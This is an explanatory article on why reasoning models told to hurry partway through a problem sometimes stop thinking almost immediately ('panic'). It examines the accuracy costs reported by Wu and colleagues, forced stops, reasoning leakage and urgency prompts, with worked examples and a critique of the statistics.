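# Why reasoning models told to hurry stop thinking early, and what it costs in accuracy

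## What happens when a reasoning model is told to hurry?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives a final answer. On hard problems in mathematics, science and programming, accuracy tends to rise with the amount of reasoning. But reasoning takes time, and people do not always want to wait. When told to hurry partway through a problem, some of these models stop reasoning within a few words and give a worse answer than they would have reached otherwise. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) called this "panic" in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* Most of the direct evidence comes from a few small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) working on mathematics and programming problems.

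### From question to answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A token is a unit of text, often only part of a word. With a reasoning model, the text normally begins with the question, followed by the model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, in which it tries approaches, works through cases and checks results. A closing marker, which is a special token or a short run of them, ends the trace, and the model then writes its answer. Benchmarks usually grade only the answer.

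The model writes the closing marker itself. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including the marker, and the trace ends when the model generates the marker. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes this ability to decide when to stop as a key property of reasoning models. It also makes the length of a trace fairly easy to change. Any text that makes the marker more likely will shorten the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is finished, and outside software can insert the marker directly.

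According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), since 7 October 2026 GPT-6 has been able to begin answering while it continues to think or use tools, and to add further findings afterwards. This may reduce the need to hurry a model, since the user has something to read in the meantime. The models that Wu and colleagues interrupted work in the older way, producing a trace, then a marker, then an answer.

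Researchers use token counts as a stand-in for time, because a model on fixed hardware writes at a fairly steady rate. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS needed more than six minutes on average for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, when Wu and colleagues ran it on Nvidia's A100 chips. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* that a single answer can take tens of thousands of tokens. The later tokens often add little once the model has in effect settled on an answer. Since much of a long trace can be redundant "overthinking", it may be sensible for a user to ask for less reasoning.

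Other laboratories can reproduce token counts, whereas seconds vary with the network and server load. But token counts are still a proxy. OpenAI's faster service tier for GPT-6 Astra, called Ultrafast, shortens the wait without requiring the model to reason any less. Models from different families also split text into tokens differently, so a thousand tokens from one family is not quite the same amount of reasoning as a thousand from another. The count also has to include the answer, because a model can go on reasoning there after its trace has ended.

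### Four ways to get an answer sooner

The simplest way to hurry a reasoning model is an urgency prompt, a line such as "be quick" that the user adds to the question. Because the line comes before any reasoning, the model can take a short route from the start, but it can also reason at full length, since nothing enforces the request. Carlon and colleagues tried several such prompts on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They included one with a token limit and another with instructions to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer.

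An effort setting also takes effect before the reasoning begins, but it relies on the developer having trained the model to associate each level with a typical amount of reasoning. The gpt-oss models have three levels (low, medium and high). OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists five positions on the ChatGPT slider: Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. The first four run on GPT-6 Sol and Pro runs on GPT-6 Astra, so a user who moves down from Pro gets a different model as well as less thinking. A lower setting makes the trace likely to be shorter, but the model still ends it by writing its own closing marker. Le Chat, the assistant from the French developer Mistral, has a button that skips the chain of thought entirely. According to Mistral's *Flash Answers*, the user clicks it before sending a question, and it stays on for later messages until clicked again.

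A speed-up instruction arrives when the reasoning is already under way. The model then has before it the question, its own unfinished trace, and a new line such as "Please answer faster". It may continue for as long as it likes. Wu and colleagues call this a soft interrupt and write it, in slightly simplified form, as

M(q, r, i) → (r′, a′)

where M is the model, q the question, r the trace so far and i the inserted text. The model's output is r′, any further reasoning, followed by a′, the answer. In their main experiments the inserted text went straight into the trace. A new message from the user would look more natural, but some models cannot take one at that point. Qwen3, for instance, supports only a single block of thinking and often fails to open and close a second one correctly.

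ChatGPT has had something close to this since 5 November 2025, when OpenAI introduced "Interrupt ChatGPT" in its release notes. During a long run, the user can click "update" and send a message, and the model adjusts without starting again. In OpenAI's example, a person researching bookshelves remembers that the wall is 72 inches wide and that drilling is not allowed. OpenAI also tells users in *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* that they can add instructions while the model is still thinking. OpenAI presents this as a way to supply information or change direction, though users can presumably also ask the model to hurry. Wu and colleagues' test does not show how ChatGPT's models respond to such a request. They could not run it on closed models because the programming interfaces gave them no way to insert text into a trace in progress.

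In a forced stop, outside software cuts the trace and writes the closing marker, so that r′ is empty and the model must begin its answer. The technique is best known from "budget forcing", which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2025. Their software adds the marker when the model has used up its token allowance, or replaces the marker with the word "Wait" to make the model keep reasoning. Wu and colleagues use two versions of the forced stop, which they call a hard interrupt. The milder version adds only the marker, while the stricter one also requires the answer in a set format, such as a box for a mathematics answer. The milder version leaves room for reasoning leakage, where the model continues reasoning inside the answer, so the user may still have to wait after the trace ends.

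Google's Gemini app has a button that looks like a forced stop. In January 2026, Josh Woodward, a vice-president at Google, announced that users could tap "Answer now" to stop the app from thinking and get an immediate answer from the 3 Flash model. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds "Answer Now" Button To Gemini App* (2026) quotes his post. Android Central's *Gemini is rolling out a new button* reports instead that the quicker answer comes without a change of model. The two accounts conflict, and Woodward is better placed to know. If a second, faster model writes the answer, the button is only partly a forced stop, and it would matter a good deal whether that model receives the unfinished trace or only the original question.

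### What an unfinished trace is worth

Hurrying a model makes sense only if a partial trace is more useful than no trace. Procedures with this property are called anytime algorithms, an idea Dean and Boddy introduced in 1988. A user can interrupt an anytime algorithm at any point and get the best solution it has so far, and its solutions should get better as it receives more time. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to language models and requires that a model be able to summarise its best solution from incomplete thinking. For a reasoning model, anytime behaviour means that answers improve steadily as the model is allowed more reasoning. Wu and colleagues define A(X) as the probability of a correct answer when the model is interrupted at the fraction X of its original trace. The model shows anytime behaviour if A(X) roughly never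 falls as X grows.

Researchers measure such a curve by cutting the model's reasoning short. The procedure in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) is typical. The model first writes several full traces for each problem, up to 16,384 tokens on competition mathematics and graduate science questions. The experimenters then cut every trace at a series of checkpoints and ask the model for a final answer based only on the part before the cut. The curve shows the average score at each checkpoint.

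Carlon and colleagues measured how Qwen3-14B's accuracy changed with the limit on its reasoning, using 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question that covers many subjects. Without any reasoning, the model got 50.4% right. With at most 512 tokens of reasoning it got 60.0%, with 2,048 tokens 70.8%, and with 8,192 tokens 76.6%, almost the same as when it was left to finish (76.8%). If a run finished before the limit, the researchers kept its answer. The gains shrank quickly, from nearly ten points for the first 512 tokens to fewer than six for the last 6,144. The gain also depends on what the reasoning contains. When the researchers replaced partial reasoning with the same length of reasoning from a different question, accuracy fell by 17.8 points.

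A curve of this shape suggests roughly how much accuracy a model should lose by hurrying. The model loses little if it stops late on the curve, but if it stops early on a question that needed a long trace, it loses most of what further reasoning would have added. Unlike a forced stop, a speed-up instruction still allows the model to continue reasoning.

### Speeding up and giving up

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both. Partway through its trace, it has found 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of 15, and has written 333 + 200 − 66 = 467. It has started a second method as a cross-check when an instruction to answer faster arrives.

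A good response would drop the second method, which is a side branch, but still do the missing step. 467 includes the 66 numbers divisible by both, so the model has to subtract them again, which leaves 401. It might also keep one short check, such as applying the same formula to the numbers from 1 to 15, which gives 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, and listing the matches (3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12) to confirm the count. Then it would close the trace and answer. All this takes a few dozen tokens. The other response is to write the closing marker right after the instruction and answer 467, because that is the latest number in the trace.

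Stopping at once is a mistake only if the trace still lacks something the answer needs. It would have been fine on an easier question, or a little later on this one. If the trace had already reached 401 and only the cross-check remained, stopping immediately would have saved time without hurting accuracy.

Wu and colleagues count a case as panic when a model ends its reasoning trace after using less than 1% of the context that remained when it was told to speed up. With 30,000 tokens left, that would mean fewer than 300 further tokens of reasoning. The context limit is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including the question, the trace and the answer. For GPT-5.5 Thinking, OpenAI gives a limit of 256,000 tokens on its paid plans, half for input and half for output. The limit sets no deadline, and a model that panics under this rule still has more than 99% of its remaining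 context available.

Here, "panic" means that the model outputs a closing marker almost immediately after an instruction to go faster. Anyone with the transcript and a token counter can check for this pattern. The rule does not determine whether anything in the model resembles alarm.

Anyone who wants to hurry reasoning models needs to know whether they really do stop thinking early when they could have continued, how much accuracy they lose by stopping, and whether better wording, outside control or training can prevent it.

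## What did the study that named panic find?

Wu and colleagues released their study in October 2025, and a longer version appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They found that telling a model to hurry barely reduces accuracy on easy mathematics problems but can reduce it by up to 30% on harder problems. The loss varies widely between models, and some models barely speed up. The 2026 version adds four open-weight models and a makeshift version of the test for one closed model.

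### Cutting a trace and continuing it

The researchers first let a model solve each problem without interruption and recorded its full reasoning trace. They then cut the trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length (the cut point), added a short text, and let the model continue. For each cut, they checked whether the final answer was correct and counted the tokens the model produced after the interruption, including both reasoning and answer. They compared this count with the number of tokens the uninterrupted run had produced after the same point. For example, if a model originally wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, a cut at 30% leaves 7,500 tokens to go, and an instruction to hurry that works should bring the count below that.

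Interrupting models at fractions of a trace makes it possible to compare problems and models whose traces differ widely in length, since two thousand tokens may be nearly all of one trace and a small part of another. Fractions are less realistic, though, because a real user doesn't know how long the trace will be and so cannot choose to interrupt at 30%.

The inserted text is a couple of sentences written in the model's own voice. They acknowledge that the user wants an answer as soon as possible and promise that "I will complete my reasoning promptly and deliver the solution without delay". The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the question, had already warned the model that the user might interrupt and told it to speed up if that happened. So the model continues from what looks like its own promise to finish soon, and this wording may itself encourage it to stop.

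The main experiments used three models: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B at its high effort setting, and Mistral's Magistral-Small-1.2, which has 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The easiest of the four problem sets was a sample of 500 school word problems from GSM8K. MATH-500 is harder, and the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an invitational exam for strong American school students, are harder still. The researchers tested programming with LiveCodeBench problems released after 1 October 2024. They ran the AIME set 16 times because it is small and its results vary from run to run. They ran everything else once, so a difference of two or three points on LiveCodeBench could easily be chance.

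### Where the instruction cost accuracy

On GSM8K and MATH-500, the models did about as well when told to speed up as when left uninterrupted, no matter where in their reasoning the instruction came, and they usually needed fewer tokens. Wu and colleagues describe the result for some models on mathematics as almost a "free lunch" on their project page.

On AIME and LiveCodeBench, by contrast, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B sometimes stopped reasoning within a few tokens of the instruction to hurry and gave a wrong answer. The researchers attribute most of the lost accuracy to these abrupt stops. They report a largest drop of 30%, but don't make clear whether they mean percentage points or a share of the original accuracy. A model that normally gets 80% right would fall to 50% in the first case and 56% in the second.

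Magistral's output stayed about as long when it was told to hurry, and Wu and colleagues do not name it among the models that panicked. A model that largely disregards the instruction avoids panic, but it also fails to give the user the faster answer they asked for. Judging it by accuracy alone would make it look better at hurrying than it is.

The instruction can also come too late to help. At a cut point of 90%, some models produced more tokens than they would have without any interruption, as Magistral did on GSM8K. The researchers attribute this to models spending tokens reflecting on the request when they could simply have finished. This is plausible, especially for short problems. If the last tenth of a trace is only a few dozen tokens long, two sentences about being quick can use as many tokens as stopping early would save.

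### Mathematics or programming?

Wu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of where accuracy falls. The paper's main text mentions both AIME and LiveCodeBench. On the project page, they write that speeding up often works well in mathematics but that performance in programming "collapses by up to 25%". Yet a figure caption in the paper's appendix describes accuracy after a speed-up instruction as comparable to that of full reasoning, except on hard AIME problems.

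In the 2026 version, when Wu and colleagues cut GPT-OSS-20B's traces at 30%, 30.5% of AIME runs met their criterion for panic. Only 8.3% of LiveCodeBench runs did, and that was the model's highest rate on LiveCodeBench at any cut point. Even if every LiveCodeBench run that met the criterion would otherwise have succeeded, panic could have lowered the model's accuracy there by only about eight percentage points. A 25% collapse in programming would have to come from Qwen3-8B, from something other than abrupt stopping, or from earlier runs that behaved differently.

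The researchers compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on the mathematics problems and found no notable trend with size. The models mostly kept their accuracy after a speed-up instruction, except for the 1.7B model on AIME. If Qwen3-8B mostly kept its accuracy on AIME and Magistral barely reacted, then GPT-OSS-20B probably accounts for most of the large AIME losses among the three main models. The researchers also report that it showed the strongest panic behaviour. Much of what the original study found about panic in mathematics may therefore be specific to GPT-OSS.

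### More models

Results from the models added in 2026 suggest that the effect is not limited to one model family. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama comprises two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to which DeepSeek transferred some of the reasoning behaviour of its much larger R1. The 70B model lost substantial accuracy on AIME when the instruction came early in its trace. It also followed the instruction more closely than the 8B model and produced much shorter traces. The 8B model is a poor test of lost accuracy on AIME because it solved only around 25% of the problems even without interruption. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano behaved much like the 70B model.

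GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8% of cases, against 30.7% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Greater size does not protect a model from panic, and in two families the larger model cut its reasoning more readily. But Qwen3 showed no such pattern, and two pairs of models are too few to conclude that panic grows with scale.

The researchers needed a workaround to test a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini. They turned off its internal reasoning and asked it to write its thinking and its answer as separate fields of an ordinary reply, so that they could cut the written thinking as they would a reasoning trace. The same pattern of early stopping appeared, but GPT-5.4-Mini performs far below its normal ability in this setup, and Wu and colleagues warn against treating the result as an evaluation of its native reasoning. The result is weak evidence about how closed models behave when hurried in ordinary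 use.

### Haste combined with new information

The other half of the study concerned problems that change while the model is working on them. In one example, the model starts looking for the smallest possible perimeter of a triangle, then learns that it should find the largest. Models often doubted the correction and continued with the original problem, a behavior the researchers call "self-doubt". Performance fell by up to 60% when the correction came late, though adding a sentence to vouch for the correction helped considerably on the easier tasks.

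In one variant the researchers combined the correction with a request for speed. They found no significant difference in accuracy between hurried and unhurried corrections, and in some cases, such as Magistral on AIME, the hurried version used fewer tokens. So mentioning limited time does not always reduce accuracy further. However, the text inserted here ended by introducing an updated reasoning process, which the model then had to write, whereas the ordinary speed-up instruction ended with a promise to deliver the solution.

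### Forced stops

The researchers also cut off the same models' reasoning themselves, at the same points. Accuracy was higher the later they did this in almost every case, so the models came close to anytime behaviour. Magistral was the exception on AIME and in programming, where it sometimes did slightly better after an interruption than when left to finish. Accuracy held up surprisingly well under the milder version of the forced stop, which only adds the closing marker. Wu and colleagues report on their project page that it did not drop much even when they stopped the models halfway.

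The effect of a forced stop on accuracy depended on how hard the problem was. Wu and colleagues sorted the AIME problems by the length of the undisturbed trace, assuming that harder problems produce longer ones. For the three main models, a forced stop had almost no effect on the problems with the shortest traces. In the middle of the range it clearly lowered accuracy, and lowered it more the earlier it came. On the problems with the longest traces, accuracy was already low, so it could not fall much further. The cuts usually fell in the middle of a sentence, but in a check with Qwen3-8B on mathematics, waiting for the end of the paragraph made no real difference to the effect of forced stops.

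The high accuracy after a mild forced stop is partly misleading because the model continues reasoning in its answer, a problem called reasoning leakage. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, answers after an early stop were up to ten times as long as answers after a complete trace. When the researchers also forced the model to begin its answer in a set format, its mathematics answers became shorter but its accuracy fell sharply. Some of the accuracy after half a trace therefore came from reasoning in the answer. Charts that plot accuracy against thinking tokens, such as those the developers of Qwen3 and Nemotron have published, can omit this extra reasoning if they leave out the length of the answer.

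In programming, the strict format barely helped. It made the model start a block of code, but the model then reasoned in the code's comments. In one example from the paper, the program must decide, for each road in a network, whether removing it would make the shortest route between two towns longer. The model wrote code to compute the distances, then filled the program with comments such as "So I'm stuck again" as it tried out conditions and tested them against the sample data.

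The condition it settled on does not work. Let *a* be the distance from the start to one end of the road, *C* the length of the road, *b* the distance from its other end to the destination, and *D* the length of the shortest route. The program first checks whether *a* + *C* + *b* = *D*, which is true if the road lies on a shortest route. It then checks whether *a* + *b* = *D* − *C*, which was supposed to rule out other equally short routes but is the same equation with *C* moved to the other side. The program will therefore call a road essential even when another route of the same length avoids it, so the forced stop led to a wrong program as well as a long wait.

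Qwen3-1.7B sometimes gave its answer first and reasoned afterwards. In one word problem, Caroline is three times older than Ben, and Ben is two times older than Chris, who is 4. When forced to answer at once, the model put 12 in the answer box. It then explained step by step that Ben is 8 and Caroline is 24, and put 24 in a second box. A user who read only the first box would have seen the wrong answer.

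GPT-OSS-120B showed less leakage than GPT-OSS-20B, and the 70B DeepSeek model showed less than the 8B one. The larger models also responded more strongly to the speed-up instruction. In both families, then, the larger model was more inclined to stop reasoning both when told to stop and when told only to hurry, even though a user who asks a model to hurry hasn't asked it to stop.

Leakage persists in newer models. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured it by looking for new thinking tags and expressions that suggest continued reasoning after a forced stop. Qwen3.5-4B leaked after nearly half of the early stops, and its rate fell for later stops before rising again towards the end of the trace. The rate for Google's Gemma4 E4B peaked at around 20% for early stops and approached zero for later ones. Qwen3.5-9B also leaked considerably after early stops and generally less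 after later ones. Much of the leakage included these expressions but no new thinking tag, so the exact rates depend on which expressions are counted.

The same audit qualifies the idea of anytime behaviour. It compared the answers available at successive points in individual traces. In every setting, they departed from steady improvement by more than random variation would explain. So a curve that rises smoothly on average can include traces in which the model had the right answer at one point and a wrong one later.

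### A lottery problem

The paper's example of panic comes from the 2024 AIME. Jen picks four different numbers from 1 to 10, and the lottery then draws four at random. She wins a prize if at least two of her numbers come up and the grand prize if all four do. The probability that she has won the grand prize, given that she has won a prize, is *m*/*n* in lowest terms, and the task is to find *m* + *n*.

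There are 210 ways to draw four numbers from ten. None of Jen's numbers come up in 15 of them and exactly one does in 80, so 210 − 15 − 80 = 115 draws win a prize. Art of Problem Solving's *2024 AIME I Problems/Problem 4* also gets 115 by counting the winning draws directly: 90 match two numbers, 24 match three and one matches all four. All the draws are equally likely, so the probability that a winning draw matches all four is 1/115, and the answer is 1 + 115 = 116.

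GPT-OSS had done nearly all of this when the instruction arrived. Its trace contained the right set-up and the figure of 115, and it had begun the direct count as a check. It had found the 90 draws with two matches and was multiplying 4 by 6 to get the draws with three. After the inserted text, it wrote one more sentence, "We have all the elements needed for the final answer", and ended its trace. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows that GPT-OSS writes its chain of thought in a channel labelled "analysis", and that its closing marker ends that message and starts another.

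The sentence was true, since only a division remained. In its answer the model went through the counting again and correctly reached 115 winning draws. It also set up the right fraction:

(1/210) ÷ (115/210)

The two 210s cancel, which leaves 1/115. GPT-OSS wrote 1/105 instead and gave 106 as its answer.

So the model kept reasoning after it closed its trace. Its answer contains a complete derivation with headings and formulas, most of which repeats earlier work, but no check of the last step. Either of two checks would have exposed the error. Exactly one of the 115 winning draws takes the grand prize, so the chance must be 1/115. Alternatively, multiplying the model's result, 1/105, by 115/210 should give 1/210, or about 0.0048, but it gives about 0.0052. Before the interruption, the model had been checking its count by a second method, and it dropped that check along with the rest of the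 trace.

The example cannot show that the instruction caused the mistake, because a model can also get a simple fraction wrong at the end of a long, unhurried trace. To find out whether the instruction made this error more likely, one would have to continue the same trace from the same point many times, with and without the inserted text, and count how often each version arrives at 116.

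## How much of the lost accuracy comes from stopping early?

When Wu and colleagues interrupted models 30% of the way through a trace and told them to speed up, over 90% of the new errors came with panic. They also attribute up to 80% of the lost performance to panic. Both figures suggest that abrupt stopping causes most of the lost accuracy, but they measure different things, and neither is an average over all the models and tasks in the study.

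A new error is a problem the model got right without the instruction to hurry but wrong with it. The 90% figure is a share of these errors at a single cut point. The 80% figure is a share of the drop in accuracy, which is smaller than the number of new errors whenever some wrong answers also become right. The researchers write "up to" 80%, so this is the highest value they found, and panic explained less of the loss elsewhere. When they report the figure, they don't say which model and task it comes from or how they calculated it.

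Panic can account for a large share of the errors and still lower accuracy only slightly, if there are few errors. Qwen3-8B panicked in only 3.8% of its AIME runs at the 30% cut point, so panic can have lowered its accuracy there by at most 3.8 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of runs, so its maximum loss is about eight times as large.

### Where the 1% line falls

Both figures depend on the 1% rule for panic, whose cutoff grows with the remaining context. Suppose a model has used 2,000 tokens when the instruction arrives, and then writes 600 more before closing its trace. If the context limit is 32,000 tokens, 30,000 remain and the cutoff is 300, so this isn't panic. The same trace counts as panic if the limit is 102,000, because 100,000 remain and the cutoff is 1,000.

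The context limit doesn't depend on how much reasoning the problem needs. Wu and colleagues used the context length recommended for each model on Hugging Face, so the threshold may differ between models. It would be more natural to compare against the original trace. Stopping after 200 tokens is abrupt if the model went on for 7,000 when uninterrupted, but hardly a change if it originally needed only 250 more.

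In practice, the exact percentage matters little for GPT-OSS-20B. Wu and colleagues recalculated its panic rate on AIME with stricter and looser thresholds:

| Cut point | Panic rate at 0.5% | At 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.1% | 27.2% | 27.3% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 18.8% | 18.9% |
| 70% | 10.7% | 11.1% | 11.4% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 4.8% |

Loosening the threshold fourfold barely raises the share of runs counted as stopping early, so nearly all the runs that stop early stop very early. The rate varies a little more on LiveCodeBench, where at the halfway point it is 5.6% with the strictest threshold and 7.1% with the others. The researchers report this check only for GPT-OSS-20B.

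They also labelled 50 interrupted runs by hand and agreed with the 1% rule on 45 of them (90%). With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could be from about 79% to 96%. They don't say whether the five disagreements were mostly runs the rule wrongly counted as panic or runs it missed.

A model that had nearly finished can also meet the criterion for panicking. Suppose the researchers cut a 10,000-token trace at 90%, with 100,000 tokens of context remaining. The original run had only 1,000 tokens to go, so a model that finishes slightly sooner than that counts as panicking. The lottery problem is a mild example, since GPT-OSS had only a division left to do. If such cases were common, we would expect panic rates to rise towards the end of the trace, but in the table they fall steeply after the 30% cut.

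This may be because AIME traces are often long enough to leave thousands of tokens after a 90% cut. Or the rates may include only runs that also ended in a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues describe panic in their abstract as abandoning reasoning and returning incorrect answers, but the definition in their main text mentions only the early close. If the rates also include right answers, then in some of the 30.5% of runs where GPT-OSS-20B stopped abruptly, it still answered correctly.

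*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* describes a method that deliberately cuts reasoning traces short. At points where the model might begin a new stretch of reasoning, the method checks a trial answer and ends the trace if the model is highly confident in it. Such a stop just after a speed-up instruction would meet the 1% criterion, but it might be what the user wanted.

### Errors that follow panic and errors that panic causes

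An invented example shows how far a share of errors can be from a share of causation. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, first uninterrupted and then with a speed-up instruction partway through:

| Invented numbers | Right after the instruction | Wrong after the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Right uninterrupted | 65 | 15 |
| Wrong uninterrupted | 3 | 17 |

The model gets 80 problems right when left alone and 68 when hurried, a loss of 12 points from 15 new errors and three new successes. Suppose also that 14 of the new errors followed panic. That is 93% of them, in line with the first of the two published figures. Dividing the same 14 errors by the 12-point loss gives 117%, which makes no sense as a share. Calculating panic's share of the loss also requires subtracting the cases in which the model panicked and its answer went from wrong to right. If all three new successes were like that,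 panicked runs would account for 11 of the 12 points, or 92%.

Some of the 14 failed runs might have failed even without the instruction to hurry, because a model usually picks its tokens partly at random and can solve a problem on one run but miss it on the next. If a model solves a problem 70% of the time, the chance that it succeeds on one run and fails on a second, separate run is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. Running 100 such problems a second time with the same prompt would therefore produce about 21 new errors and about 21 new successes, leaving accuracy at about 70%.

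This effect should be smaller in the Berkeley experiment, because the interrupted run starts with the first part of the original trace and so can diverge less from it. The three new successes in the example give a rough idea of the effect's size. If hurrying a model rarely helps, most of those successes are luck, and at least a similar number of the new errors are probably luck too.

Panic may also be more common on some problems than on others. If a model tends to close its trace when its reasoning is going badly, runs with panic would have more wrong answers than other runs even if stopping early did no harm. Many answers that are wrong partway through a trace are still wrong at the end. Counting only problems that the model originally solved removes those it had no chance of solving, but keeps those it could easily have gotten wrong.

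### Why the stop is still the main suspect

The instruction almost certainly makes the model stop. When it was added after the first 30% of the original trace, GPT-OSS-20B stopped reasoning almost immediately in nearly a third of AIME runs. In the original run, the model had continued from the same point, on the same question, for the other 70% of the trace. Chance differences between runs are very unlikely to produce that many endings so soon after the cut.

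The new errors are also concentrated in the runs that stopped early. If the 90% figure holds for GPT-OSS-20B on AIME, then about 30% of the runs produced at least nine-tenths of the new errors, and a run with panic would be about 20 times as likely as a run without it to end in a new error. All the runs received the same instruction, so the instruction seems to have done little damage when the model kept reasoning. Luck could explain this pattern only if the unlucky runs were almost exactly the ones with panic.

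Forced stops provide some experimental support for the idea that stopping early itself lowers accuracy. When outside software closes every trace at the same point, the model doesn't choose which runs end early, so a tendency to stop early on difficult problems cannot explain the errors. Earlier forced stops generally reduce accuracy more on AIME, so a model that closes its own trace at 30% would quite plausibly lose accuracy for the same reason.

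The comparison is imperfect, though. In Wu and colleagues' example of a forced stop on a school word problem, the inserted text also mentions the user's limited time, so the model is being hurried as well as stopped. And forced stops happen on every run, while panic happens only on some. A model's own stops would do less harm than forced ones if it mostly panics when it already has a likely answer, and more if it mostly panics when it is lost.

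A test with Chain of Draft, a technique for making models write shorter reasoning, also suggests that stopping early lowers accuracy. When Qwen3-8B used it, its panic rate on AIME at the 30% cut rose from 3.8% to 13.1%, and the speed-up instruction lowered its accuracy more than it had without the technique. But shorter reasoning steps could also have left the model with less to build on, which would lower accuracy whether or not it stopped early.

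On this evidence, abrupt stopping probably causes most of GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy loss on AIME, but we don't know whether its share is closer to 60% or 90%. The case is weaker for the other models because the researchers report less detail about them.

### Rerunning the same traces

The most direct test would be to resume the same trace with the same speed-up instruction, but keep the model from ending it by setting the probability of the closing marker to zero for, say, the next 2,000 tokens. If accuracy recovers, the early stop caused the loss. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that would otherwise have stopped may just repeat itself. Reading the added text and trying several lengths would help.

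A second test would replace the instruction with neutral text of the same length and in the same voice, such as a remark that the user is still connected and has nothing to add. This would check whether the interruption itself does some of the harm, as it might have in the lottery problem, where the instruction interrupted a multiplication that GPT-OSS never finished. If neutral text led to as many abrupt stops and errors as the speed-up instruction, the request for speed would not be the cause.

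As with the lottery problem, the researchers would also need to continue each trace several times with nothing inserted, to see how often a right answer turns wrong by chance.

In the invented example, suppose that on average 4 of the 14 panicked runs fail when the model continues from the cut, and 5 fail when it receives the instruction but cannot close its trace. Stopping early would then explain 9 of the 14 errors. Of the other five, four would have happened anyway, and one would come from some other effect of the instruction, such as careless reasoning. Panic would have caused 9 of the 15 new errors (60%), although it came before 14 of them (93%).

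Wu and colleagues report none of these three tests for speed-up instructions. They tried a second wording of the text used to vouch for a correction and found no significant difference in performance, but they don't report trying a second wording of the request to hurry. Their data may already contain part of the answer. They ran the AIME problems 16 times, so they should be able to estimate how often GPT-OSS-20B fails a problem it solved on another run, at least when it starts from the beginning. They can't make the same estimate for LiveCodeBench, which they ran only once. Their code and data are available under an open licence, so another group could run the missing tests on GPT-OSS-20B, the model that panicked most in the main experiments.

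## Does an urgent request at the start do the same harm?

The few experiments on urgency prompts, which come with the question, have found little or no loss of accuracy, even on hard questions. But they used different tasks, wording and, for the most part, models from Wu and colleagues, so it remains unclear whether an early request is safer than one made partway through.

### Adding "I'm in a big hurry"

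In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight models 2,017 questions, each with and without an urgent sentence at the end. They picked the sentence at random from a list of ten that included "I'm in a big hurry right now. Please give me the answer quickly!!!", and ran everything five times. The questions came from OpenbookQA, which tests common-sense science; GSM8K, which contains school math word problems; and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

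Only two of the six are reasoning models. One is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the larger of the two DeepSeek models that Wu and colleagues tested. The other is QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, urgent | Output tokens, normal | Output tokens, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 70B | OpenbookQA | 95.8% | 95.9% | 784 | 683 |
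| DeepSeek 70B | GSM8K | 92.9% | 93.8% | 464 | 441 |
| DeepSeek 70B | GPQA-Diamond | 33.8% | 38.0% | 5,106 | 5,065 |
| QwQ-32B | OpenbookQA | 96.2% | 96.6% | 793 | 695 |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 96.2% | 96.6% | 759 | 655 |
| QwQ-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 59.5% | 62.4% | 6,847 | 6,332 |

On the two easier sets, none of the six models gained or lost as much as one percentage point. On GPQA, both reasoning models did better when told to hurry, by 4.1 and 2.9 points. The paper gives these gains as 12.2% and 4.9%, which are relative changes (4.1 points is 12.2% of the original 33.8%).

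Panic seems to have been rare or absent in both models, so the result doesn't contradict what Wu and colleagues found about it. Average output fell by 0.8% for the DeepSeek model and 7.5% for QwQ-32B. If the DeepSeek model had ended its reasoning immediately on even a tenth of the GPQA questions, its average output should have fallen by about a tenth, unless its other traces grew longer.

### Did haste improve the answers?

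Wang and colleagues write that five of the six models became more accurate on GPQA under urgency. In their full results, all six improved, three of them by less than half a point.

The larger gains could still be partly luck. Over the five repeats, the DeepSeek model got 335 of 990 answers right without the urgent sentence and 376 with it. If the answers in each condition were independent and equally likely to be right, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 percentage points. The DeepSeek model's gain would be just under two standard errors, and QwQ-32B's about 1.3. The actual standard error is probably somewhat smaller, because a model gets some questions right every time and others wrong every time. But all five repeats use the same 198 questions, so we can't tell from them whether the gain would carry over to other questions. The paper includes significance tests for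 another of its experiments but none for this one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that haste led the models to take more efficient routes and skip needless exploration, during which they might have made things up. The token counts give this little support. The DeepSeek model had the largest gain in accuracy but shortened its output by only 41 tokens out of 5,106. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, which are not reasoning models, cut theirs by around 7% and gained almost no accuracy. The explanation may still be right, because a few rambling traces could have become much shorter while others grew, leaving the average almost unchanged. Checking this would require looking at the questions whose answers changed.

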